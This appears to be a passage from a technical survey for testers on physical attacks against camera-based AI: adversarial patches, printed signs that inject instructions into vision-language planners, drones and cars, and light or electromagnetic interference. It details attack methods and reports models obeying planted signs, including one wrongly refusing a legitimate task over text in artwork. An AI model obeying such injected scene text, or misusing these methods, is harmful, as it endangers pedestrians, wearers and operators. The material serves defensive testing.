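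The conference paper mentions ten real scenes but gives no success counts for them. The counts appear in an extended version of *PhysPatch* (2025). For that version, the team printed patches and photographed them with a phone.

| Model | Digital patch, successes in 10 scenes | Printed patch, successes in 10 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
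| Gemini 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

Printing the patches nearly halved PhysPatch's successes, although the team had optimised for rotation, lighting and apparent sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original. PhysPatch succeeded in 8 of 40 printed trials, and the best rival method succeeded in 2. The rates for each model are very rough because they come from only ten scenes. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The trials used still photographs from one camera, and no vehicle drove past the patches.

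### Natural-looking patches made by querying the model

*Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, also at AAAI 2026) describes an attack that needs no substitute encoders and uses only the text that the target model returns. A program makes small random changes to a patch, checks which ones bring the model's answer closer to the chosen sentence, and adjusts the patch in the average direction of those changes. It may query the model up to 10,000 times, which is easy on one's own computer but may be slow, expensive or conspicuous with a commercial service.

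To make the patch look natural, the optimisation starts with a picture of something ordinary, such as a dog, and rewards similarity to the neighbouring parts of the scene and to the image's overall texture. The disguise barely reduced the attack's success. In one comparison, patches that began as a dog produced the exact target sentence 87.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for patches that began as noise.

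The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2, all open models from 2022 and 2023, on classification, captioning and questions about images. In digital tests on three image collections, the models gave the exact target answer, "I don't know", in 84.5% to 90.1% of cases. Three earlier attacks produced that answer in 56.5% to 84.7% of cases. In the physical test, which used 100 photographs of printed patches placed in real surroundings, the rate fell to 71.5% to 75.7%.

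They reported no result for the same scenes without a patch, and a model might say "I don't know" about any poor photograph. Their second target sentence partly makes up for this. No model would produce its absurd threat to destroy the world by accident, yet the printed patches made the models produce it word for word about 70% of the time. That is good evidence of a real effect on these four models. But the team didn't break the results down by distance or angle, and the patch's training allowed its apparent size to vary by only 15% either way. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so this covers roughly 0.9 to 1.2 times the original distance, a much smaller range than a robot covers when it crosses a room.

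### Patches against robot-control models

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on vision-language-action models. They tested it in simulation on a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They designed white-box patch attacks to push the robot's movement as far as possible from the correct one. With a patch that resembled a small object in the scene, the robot failed 64% of tasks about spatial relations and 94.6% of long tasks. It failed every time with a patch on its own arm.

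The results table doesn't show how often the robot fails with no patch, which is needed to interpret these figures. Yan and colleagues say that completion rates were already lower on some groups of tasks. They also stopped every attempt after 200 control steps, which may have cut off some long tasks that the robot would have finished. Ordinary black and white speckle noise over the whole image caused failure in 85% of tasks on average, more than the object patch did. The model is evidently fragile, but much of the damage may not require a carefully computed pattern. The arm patch is more convincing because it defeated all four groups of tasks, which no type of noise did.

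*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a harder aim than making a robot fail, because a single natural-looking patch must steer the robot towards a movement the attacker has chosen. The VLA-Fool team did not print anything and lists real robots as future work.

### When a patch transfers to another model

An attacker often doesn't know which model a product uses. A patch can still work because many vision-language models use the same pretrained image encoder or closely related ones, most often versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. If a patch makes the encoder output the features of a stop sign, every language model that receives this output receives the same error.

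The strongest results for transfer between models come from simulated driving. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put patches on a virtual bus shelter and a virtual billboard. Three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, then recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. In a companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the group tested patches on models they had not been optimised for, and the patches kept 73% to 91% of their original success rate.

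The group attributes this largely to shared CLIP encoders and reports that OmniDrive, which uses a different encoder, EVA-CLIP, was partly isolated. There is little evidence of that isolation in the vulnerability scores, which were 0.81 for OmniDrive and 0.82 for Dolphins, the most exposed model. A different encoder may stop a particular patch, but it doesn't remove the weakness. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), which tested patches for infrared cameras, also includes people whom a CLIP encoder and an EVA-CLIP encoder each mistook for animals or objects.

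PhysPatch transferred far less well than the patch on the bus shelter, and the likely reasons are the models attacked and the aims of the attacks. Fernandez's group attacked small, specialised driving models and had to change which of a few actions the model chose, while PhysPatch had to make large general models name a specific absent object. Guo and colleagues had left out Dolphins and similar models because they considered them overfitted to narrow driving data. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the patches in both studies took up a similar share of the picture's width. The strict limit on how far PhysPatch could change each pixel doesn't explain it either. When Guo and colleagues made that limit four times looser, success rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

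Transfer can also fail when a product crops or shrinks the image differently, or when its language model gives more weight to the rest of the scene. If a patch fails to transfer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the product is safe. A tester with access to the product's own model can run a much harder test by computing a patch directly against it.

### Controls for a tester

The tester should photograph each scene at least three times, with no patch, with a random pattern of the same size in the same place, and with the adversarial patch. The clean scene shows which errors the model makes anyway. The random pattern shows which errors come from covering part of the scene or adding something colourful. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of clean trials, 45% with a random pattern and 60% with the adversarial patch. The random pattern adds 35 points and the adversarial design adds only 15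 more, so the owner's main problem is that even an ordinary bright poster can confuse the robot.

Guo and colleagues included a clean condition but no random patch. The two older attacks partly fill that gap, because their patches often resembled noise and mostly failed. According to the extended version, the successful patches partly resembled the target object. An attack that targets a particular object therefore needs another control, such as a faint, ordinary picture of a stop sign, to show how much of the effect comes from that resemblance.

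Testers should try all versions at the same distances, angles and lighting conditions, including the farthest point at which the system has to act. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns readable signs, varied the distance from 1 to 5 metres as well as the angle, lighting and blur. The same plan suits printed patterns on walls or clothing. Testers should keep the results for each distance separate, because an average can hide a patch that works perfectly at the one distance where the robot decides whether to stop. They should also note whether any patch filter was running, so that a blocked patch doesn't count as evidence about the model itself.

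The tester should photograph a patch in many scenes, because a patch that suits one wall will succeed repeatedly there. For a moving camera, the tester should record the whole approach and count consecutive errors. In the simulated drives by Fernandez and colleagues, errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, with frames half a second apart. That is about three to four seconds, too long for a system that ignores only single bad frames to filter out.

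## Testing cameras with written instructions in view

An attacker can write a sign by hand but needs a computer to design an adversarial patch. A *typographic attack* is writing that makes a model misidentify an object, such as the word "taxi" on a note beside a clock. A *physical prompt injection* is writing in the scene that changes what the system does next, such as where a robot puts an object. A tester can check for a typographic attack by asking the model what it sees, but has to give the system a task and record its action to check for a physical prompt injection.

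### When a word replaces the object

CLIP and similar encoders classify a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of possible labels and choosing the closest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\, \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\, E_{\text{text}}(y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is a label, and the cosine is largest when their embeddings point in the same direction. Because CLIP was trained on captions, a written word in the picture can move the picture's embedding towards the label for that word. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that accepts an instruction to read or ignore the text. These instructions made the encoder more resistant to misleading stickers, though someone still has to decide which instruction to give and when.

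Goh and colleagues demonstrated the weakness in CLIP in 2021. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) confirmed it in leading vision-language models. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), such models wrote the misleading text themselves.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured how handwritten words affect image recognition, using 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes. They made a clean version of each photograph by covering the writing in the note's own colour. Each model had to label the photograph with either the object's name or the written word. Across 99 encoders, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the writing visible. One version of CLIP fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, which means it chose the written word about two times in three.

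The LLaVA models use the same encoder. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about 58%, but the one with 34 billion scored 85%, so a larger language model can partly correct the encoder's mistake. Larger models don't always do better, though, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 points and GPT-4o lost fewer than 3. By 2025, the strongest models had largely stopped mistaking a clock for a taxi, at least when the question offered both answers, but they still followed written instructions.

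### When a word becomes an order

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed a printed note below three coloured baskets on a table with fruit and vegetables, then photographed the scene. They gave the photograph and a sorting command to three models, which returned plans for a robot arm. Notes containing an instruction misled Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% of trials, GPT-4o in 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. A friendly note with no instruction never caused this kind of error.

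The team also searched each model's written reasoning for references to the note, which splits the success rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{compliance} \mid \text{mention}).$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those. Gemini mentioned it more often (52.1%) but complied less often (56.4%). Qwen's rates were lower, at 24.2% and 20.7%. A model may process a note without mentioning it, so the mention rate probably underestimates how often the text had some influence. Separating the two rates is still useful for repairs, because a model that rarely mentions notes may become easier to attack when its reading improves, unless its compliance also falls.

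The kind of note mattered more than the layout of the table. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a system or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the user's command had stated a rule for the note to replace, and in those cases they succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o.

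Each model faced only 189 different combinations of note, layout and command. The team repeated each combination ten times at the setting that makes a model's answers least random, so the 5,670 trials provide less evidence than 5,670 different combinations would. The study also stopped at the planning stage, so no robot arm moved.

### CHAI: choosing the words and the look together

The clearest evidence that a sign's appearance matters comes from Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Their attacker can query the target model and knows its task and system prompt, but has no access to its internals. The aim is a single sign that works in many views of a scene:

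$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t}\big].$$

The attack $\pi$ combines the sign's wording with visual features such as the colours of the letters and the background. The function $g$ adds the sign to image $I_i$, $f$ is the target model and $p$ is its prompt. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $y_i^{t}$.

There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first stage, a language model proposes short phrases, the program tests each one on the target in plain high-contrast colours, and the results guide the next proposal. This produces a small dictionary of candidate phrases. The second stage samples combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the most successful, and draws the next samples mostly from similar combinations.

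The team tried this on three tasks. In simulated emergency landings, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In DriveLM, a driving system, a model answers questions about six camera views. The attacker wanted it to choose an unsafe manoeuvre, such as driving on while pedestrians crossed. In CloudTrack, a drone searched for a police car, and the attacker put writing on a civilian car. The two kinds of attack can overlap here, because a false label on the car also sends the drone after the wrong target.

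The table gives the share of images in which the model produced the attacker's answer. The new images played no part in the search.

| Task | Model | No sign, new images | CHAI, images used in the search | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 8B | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
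| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 8B | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o's results barely change on new images, so the signs did not depend on a particular view. InternVL's driving result is much weaker than it looks, because the model gave the unsafe answer in a third of cases even without a sign. The 95.5% figure for tracking in the paper's introduction does not appear in its tables.

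In a simulation that let the drone act on its decisions, it always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign. The team then tested printed signs with a small robotic car that faced another vehicle. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to drive on for 4.3% of the photographs from the car's camera. This rose to 87.8% with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with it nearby. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1% respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The car results measure how often the models gave the command to drive on, not how often the car would have crashed. The comparison photographs also had no blank sign, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from having an extra object in view.

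SceneTAP, an earlier attack, uses a vision-language model to choose misleading text and a natural place for it in one known image. On the images used in CHAI's search, SceneTAP succeeded in 6.3% of landing cases with GPT-4o and 77.0% of tracking cases. It succeeded far less often than CHAI on landing, but it was built to change answers about a picture and doesn't refine its text after a failure. Burbano's team also optimised CHAI for single landing images, and success rose to 84.4% on those images but fell to 48.4% on new ones. An attacker who tailors the text to one exact view therefore gains less on that view than they lose when the camera moves.

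Overall, the choice of words mattered more than the choice of colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 6.3% of cases with poorly chosen words in optimised colours, 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.8% with the full method. A tester who tries only black text on white paper could underestimate the risk almost threefold. Access to the model's internals did not clearly improve the results further.

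CHAI also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which some bystanders might not understand. The team showed individual examples but gave no success rates for these languages.

### A sign written without the user's question

An attacker in the street rarely knows what a user has asked. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* therefore assumes an attacker who knows the assistant's public name but cannot query the system or see the user's request. In a small trial with four models, all four followed a written instruction addressed to the right name, two followed it when it had no name, and none followed it when it was addressed to a wrong name.

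A language model writes about 100 candidate instructions. An open model then tries to read each one in varied scenes, and the attacker keeps the one it reads most accurately. The attacker chooses where to put the sign by using CLIP to estimate which parts of the scene attract most of a model's attention.

In simulated streets and buildings, the signs succeeded more than 70% of the time for most combinations of ten models and three tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%. On a real vehicle with a camera, success in navigation tasks ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. The table shows how the success rate varied with the conditions for four of these models.

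| Condition on the real vehicle | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1 Pro | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 99% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 m away | 82% | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 5 m away | 36% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Seen at 45° | 69% | 70% | 71% | 53% |
| Seen at 60° | 12% | 31% | 9% | 3% |
| Daylight | 98% | 100% | 98% | 61% |
| Night | 95% | 97% | 91% | 55% |

Darkness made little difference, but the results at 60° do not support the paper's description of the attack as highly robust to viewpoint. Simulation had been misleading at that angle, because GPT-4o still followed the simulated sign in 61% to 76% of cases. Distance matters mainly because it shrinks the letters. A larger sign would work from farther away, and a vehicle driving towards a sign will eventually get close enough to read it. Testers should record the height of the letters in pixels as well as the distance in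 metres.

The effect of the sign's language varied widely between models. GPT-4o followed English signs in 95% of cases and Chinese, French or Spanish ones in 87% to 88%. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 98% to between 19% and 24%, and Llama from 92% to between 12% and 18%. Testing only with English signs could therefore miss a serious weakness in some products but not in others.

These high rates depend on a generous definition of success, which requires only that the attacker's target word appear somewhere in the answer. A navigation system might output "stop" for a good reason, or while explaining that it will ignore the sign. The study does not report how often the target word appears when there is no sign.

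### Photographs from smart glasses

*Devil in the Lens* applies a stricter standard to wearable cameras. The researchers put printed notes in indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs through Meta smart glasses, varying the distance, angle, light and position of the note. They assume the attacker knows the type of scene, such as a staircase, but not the wearer's question. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer achieved the attacker's aim. In the navigation task, for example, an attack succeeded only if the tested model gave the wrong direction as its own answer, without attributing it to the note.

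They tested 12 models on six aims. The table shows six of the models, with bright photographs taken within 2 metres of the note.

| Model | Refuses to help | Wrong direction | Hazard called safe | Person described negatively | Event described negatively | Offensive word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 8% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
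| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% | 92% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% | 54% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All 12 models failed on at least one aim. The third column is the most worrying, because a blind wearer who asks whether the way ahead is clear might walk towards stairs. Most of the rates are multiples of one in 26, so each is probably based on about 26 photographs. Zero successes in 26 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%.

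Larger models generally failed more often, perhaps because they read the notes more reliably. A model's record on one task is poor evidence about how it will do on another. The Qwen family was among the worst here but included the most resistant model in Samarakoon's sorting task.

The distance tests, which combine the six aims, gave much lower rates than the tests on the vehicle. GPT-4o failed in 26% of photographs at 1 metre and in none at 2.5 metres. The distance tests' stricter definition of success and harder aims probably explain part of the gap, as does the use of the assistant's name on the vehicle signs. The researchers also photographed notes in Chinese and German, and notes in fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light, but gave no separate rates for them.

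### Signs that a system should obey

A car that ignored all writing would resist every attack in this section, but it would also drive past a "road closed" sign. The words of an instruction are not enough to establish its purpose. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that the same instruction to turn right can steer a car around a roadblock, advertise a car park or send the car off a cliff.

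They gave seven models both helpful and misleading text. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, which looks like a perfect result, but it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o followed 8.0% and 65.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed slightly more misleading text (11.5%) than helpful text (9.3%). A simple score exposes the problem. If $H$ is the share of helpful signs that the system follows and $M$ the share of misleading ones, then

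$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H + (1 - M)\big)$$

is 50% for a system that ignores all writing. GPT-4o scores 78.5%, GPT-5 about 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 49%. Chang's team added the text to the images digitally, so these figures don't predict how a robot would treat real signs, but a tester can calculate the same score for any product. A filter that removed all embedded instructions from an image-editing system brought both $M$ and $H$ down to zero.

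A system that lets signs forbid actions but never order them can still be attacked, although a false "stop" usually does less harm than a false "go". In the sorting experiment, a note that forbade the correct basket succeeded in 67% of trials on average across the three models, and an attacker could use such notes to halt a warehouse. Checking who wrote a sign doesn't solve the problem either. Burbano and colleagues note that a household can list the people its devices should obey, whereas a car must respond to a road worker it has never met. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the surroundings and the task. Chang and colleagues separate reading signs from making that judgement, and this defence needs its own tests.

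A test set should therefore include harmless signs of several kinds. The examples below come mostly from Chang's and Samarakoon's studies.

| Sign in view | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stop sign or "road closed" on the route | Stop or find another route, even after an order to drive on |
| Wet paint, or an appliance out of use | Leave it alone and tell the user |
| Exit sign, shelf label or medicine label that the task requires | Read it and use it |
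| Advertisement with an arrow, or words in an artwork | Carry on with the task |
| Friendly note with no instruction | Carry on with the task |

Models sometimes ignore warnings that apply to their task and sometimes act on text or symbols that don't. In Chang's demonstrations, a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o picked up a toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint, and refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. In edited street scenes, a driving model followed the arrow on a billboard and ignored a "road closed" sign.

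Some signs should use identical words in scenes that call for opposite responses, so that a model cannot pass by recognising suspicious vocabulary. Testers should also ask the model to transcribe each sign in a separate trial. If it cannot read a sign at 5 metres, its failure to follow an attack at that distance is not evidence of good judgement, and it will miss a real warning there too.

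## Testing cameras with light, electromagnetic interference and sound

An attacker can use a laser, projector, radio transmitter or loudspeaker for just a second and leave nothing in the scene, whereas a sign or patch stays there until someone removes it. The light, radio and sound signals enter the camera at different points, and most leave a characteristic mark on the picture.

### Saturation by bright light

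A pixel saturates because its material can release only a limited amount of electric charge. In an 8-bit picture, the recorded value is roughly

$$p = \min\big(k\,(L_{\text{scene}} + L_{\text{attack}}),\; 255\big),$$

where $L_{\text{scene}}$ and $L_{\text{attack}}$ are the two amounts of light and $k$ is the camera's sensitivity. Suppose a wall has the value 60 and a person in front of it has 120. If the attacker's beam adds 100 to both, they become 160 and 220, and the person's outline survives. If it adds 200, both become 255, and no later processing can recover the outline.

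Blinding a camera with a beam of light leaves a white or coloured blotch in the picture, often with a tint over the rest. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) note in *They See Me Rollin'* that in bright surroundings the effect fades quickly away from the centre of the beam, and that a tint does little harm to software that relies on edges and fine detail. Blinding is also conspicuous, because the picture changes suddenly and the camera shortens its exposure to compensate.

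Petit and colleagues tested lasers against the cameras of automated vehicles in 2015. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong pointed lasers at face recognition cameras, so blinding cameras is one of the few sensor attacks known to have been used outside the laboratory.

To test robot models at scale, Lu and colleagues recorded the pattern a laser made in a camera's image and added it to other images at three strengths. This saves much work, but a strength of 0.5 in software does not correspond to a specific distance or beam. Testers still need trials with the real camera and its automatic exposure switched on. These trials should take place in an enclosure, because a beam that blinds a camera may also injure eyes.

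### Projected images and near-infrared light

An image projected onto a road or a wall is an in-band signal. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) showed that driver assistance cameras can detect such projections as real obstacles. *GhostImage* (2020) describes projecting directly into the lens, which adds an object to the picture that nobody at the scene can see.

A projector can only add light, so it works badly in daylight. Köhler and colleagues put outdoor light at about 400 lux at sunset and over 30,000 lux at midday. A projector that casts 400 lux on a wall would double the light on it at sunset but add little more than 1% at midday. Dark surfaces weaken the projection further because they reflect less of it. Indoor and evening trials are therefore the most informative, and an attack that fails at noon may still work on the same camera at night.

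Near-infrared light is outside the range an ordinary camera is meant to record, but the camera's silicon chip still responds to it. Manufacturers put a filter in front of the chip to block this light, but no filter blocks all of it, so a strong enough signal still gets through. Xiao and colleagues call this a non-ideal cutoff. The picture then shows a pale or purplish patch where a person at the scene sees nothing. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used infrared light against face recognition. Many security cameras move the filter aside at night to use infrared lamps, so a tester should test day and night modes separately.

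### Optimised light against vision-language models

In April 2026, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, described a coloured triangle of light that makes models misidentify what they see. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles of its corners. A genetic algorithm tries a set of triangles, keeps the most effective, mixes and alters them, and repeats. It looks for the triangle $\Theta$ that solves

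$$\min_{\Theta}\; \log\big(p(\bar{t} \mid I_{\Theta}) + \epsilon\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid I_{\Theta})\big).$$

Here $I_{\Theta}$ is the lit picture, $p(\bar{t} \mid I_{\Theta})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label $\bar{t}$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The entropy $H$ is high when the model spreads probability over many labels. The attacker needs up to 10,000 evaluations per picture and access to these probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

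The digital test used 300 photographs of 30 kinds of object, and each model chose from 80 labels. The triangle was half transparent, and its size limit meant it could cover at most about 5% of a square picture. The last column gives the net loss as a share of the answers that were correct without the light.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, best earlier lighting attack | Accuracy, triangle | Correct answers lost to the triangle |
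|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 29% | 70% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 23% | 77% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 36% | 63% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 11% | 88% |

Zhao and colleagues then gave pictures optimised against these encoders to six models that answer in text. GPT-4 judged the answers to questions about the pictures. The share it marked correct fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5, from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 45% to 3% for OpenFlamingo. Captions were less affected, with scores falling by 15 to 28 points on a 100-point scale of consistency. The team calls this a transfer attack, but the pictures for LLaVA were optimised against the same OpenAI encoder that LLaVA uses, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would affect products with an unknown encoder. All six models are at least two years old.

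The comparison also doesn't include a triangle of the same size with a random position and colour, which would serve the same purpose as the random pattern in a patch test.

For the physical tests, the team shone a flashlight through a coloured triangular mask onto household objects and filmed each for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. They measured the share of frames that a model misclassified, but only for individual sample clips, so the rates aren't averages over many scenes. The models ranked differently than in the digital tests. OpenAI's CLIP had lost the most accuracy digitally but was among the models less affected by the real light. For captions and questions, the study gives only examples of physical attacks, such as a backpack misidentified as a vase and a computer mouse as a remote control. The study shows that a spot of light can cause such errors, but not how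 often it would do so in an ordinary room.

### Coloured bands from a rolling shutter

Most cameras have a CMOS chip with a *rolling shutter*, which exposes and reads the picture one row at a time. A flash that lasts for only part of the frame brightens only some rows. These appear as one or more horizontal bands in the colour of the light, while the rest of the picture looks normal.

The width of a band follows from the timing. A row picks up the flash if its exposure overlaps the flash at any moment, so the number of affected rows is approximately

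$$N \approx \frac{t_{\text{exp}} + t_{\text{on}}}{\Delta t},$$

where $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the exposure time of each row, $t_{\text{on}}$ is the length of the flash and $\Delta t$ is the delay between one row and the next. If a camera reads 1,080 rows in 20 milliseconds, then $\Delta t$ is about 18.5 microseconds. The table shows what a flash of 1 millisecond does at different exposures.

| Exposure of each row | Calculation | Rows affected | Share of the picture |
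|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 1 ÷ 0.0185 | About 54 | 5% |
| 1 ms | (1 + 1) ÷ 0.0185 | About 108 | 10% |
| 10 ms | (10 + 1) ÷ 0.0185 | About 594 | 55% |

In dim light the camera needs a long exposure, so even a very short flash spreads over much of the picture and the attacker loses fine control. In bright light the flash produces narrow bands, but it may be too weak to show up against daylight.

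Köhler and colleagues measured the delay on a surveillance camera at 18.5 microseconds. That camera scans 2,160 rows per frame and discards half of them, so a flash during the discarded half leaves no mark. A tester who sees no band in one frame should check the next few before recording a pass.

Sayles and colleagues had shown that the effect could fool a classifier when the attacker controlled all the light on a single object. Köhler's team extended it to cluttered scenes and uncontrolled light. They produced bands on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, including a webcam, home security cameras and a phone. An eighth camera, which exposed all its rows at once, showed none. On two cameras, the formula's predictions closely matched the number of rows they counted.

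To measure the effect on object detection, the team overlaid recorded bands on driving and surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. At the exposure the surveillance camera set automatically on a cloudy day, the densest pattern hid 82% of objects from one detector, SSD, and 51% from a slower and more accurate one, Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 75%, which conflicts with the 82% result, so the figures are only a rough guide. Many narrow bands disrupted detection more than a single wide one with the same amount of light, probably because they cut across more edges.

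The attacker could not see the camera's picture, so the bands fell on random rows and could not be aimed at a particular object. Both detectors also predate current vision-language models. *Rolling Colors* (2022) describes an attack with a more specific aim, to mislead traffic light recognition.

Bands are much harder to detect automatically than blinding. Köhler and colleagues tuned a detector that compared consecutive frames so that it gave no false alarms on normal video. It caught every case of blinding but, in the worst setting, only 6.55% of the frames with bands. A small network trained to recognise bands reached about 99% accuracy, although its training and test patterns came from the same camera.

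### Lost and misplaced rows on the camera's data link

A short cable or circuit track carries the raw picture from the image chip to the processor. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains why electromagnetic interference there produces purple stripes and pictures that combine two different moments.

Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter. Rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red filters, and the processor works out the colours from this fixed order. When interference corrupts a row, the receiver in the researchers' main test device replaces it with the next good row. The table shows what happens to the colours when rows 2 and 5 are lost.

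| Place in memory | Filters the processor expects | Row that lands there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue and green | Row 1, blue and green | Correct |
| 2 | Green and red | Row 3, blue and green | Wrong colours |
| 3 | Blue and green | Row 4, green and red | Wrong colours |
| 4 | Green and red | Row 6, green and red | Correct |

The rows with wrong colours usually look purple, because the processor reads the strong green values as red and blue. The stripe starts where an odd number of rows is lost and ends where another odd number is lost. Losing an even number of rows together leaves the colours unchanged. Grey, black and white areas also keep their colours, because their red, green and blue values are equal. A tester could therefore miss the fault by filming a grey wall, so a colourful scene is a better test.

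The lost rows also leave a gap at the end of the frame. The processor does not clear its memory between frames, so the last rows of the previous picture remain in the gap. If the interference destroys the end-of-frame marker, rows from the next picture may fill the gap. When many rows are lost, the picture has a visible seam, and a car or person can appear cut in two or in an old position.

Jiang and colleagues induced these faults in eight cameras, including dashboard cameras, a home camera and a phone. They displayed 100 street scenes on a monitor and filmed them with three of the cameras. A single stripe changed the output of four object detectors in 82.7% to 98.5% of attacks. An attack counted as successful if any object in a busy street disappeared, appeared or changed its label, so these rates don't show near-full control over the output. On average across the detectors, something disappeared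 in 77.2% of attacks, something appeared in 60.0% and a label changed in 27.8%. A detector's output can also differ between two frames without interference, so a tester should film each scene twice without interference and subtract the rate of change between those recordings from the attack's success rate.

In the main tests, the attack's maximum range was 1.5 to 8.2 centimetres, depending on the camera. A directional antenna extended it to just over 30 centimetres. To place a stripe at a chosen height, the team had to synchronise the attack with the camera's faint emissions. They hid or created particular objects in a few demonstrations, but they describe the set-up for these as ideal, and an attacker in the street would rarely have access to the camera's live picture.

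Interference can also enter before the camera converts the signal to numbers. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the analogue signal inside the image sensor, which produced rainbow-like colours. Every row then arrives complete and passes the digital checks, even though it contains false values.

### Range, power and repeatability of interference

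Jiang also led the broadest review of this kind of attack, *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), which analysed more than 80 publications from 2000 to August 2025. Most of the attacks required the attacker to touch the device or stand very close to it. Attacks that coupled through an electric field worked from at most 7 centimetres away, and those that coupled through a magnetic field from at most 15 centimetres. Radiated waves sometimes worked from beyond 6 metres, but the examples cited for that distance were attacks on a laser scanner and a smart speaker, not a camera.

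Power alone is a limited measure of an attack. In the 1990s researchers studied kilowatt-range equipment that could disrupt or destroy electronics, whereas since 2013 they have falsified signals with less than 10 watts. Many papers assume that a stronger amplifier or a better antenna would extend the range of their attacks, but Jiang, Long and colleagues found that hardly any had tested this. Even when waves spread freely, reaching ten times as far takes a hundred times the power, and fields very close to the source fade faster than that. A successful attack at 30 centimetres therefore doesn't show that the same attack would work from across the street.

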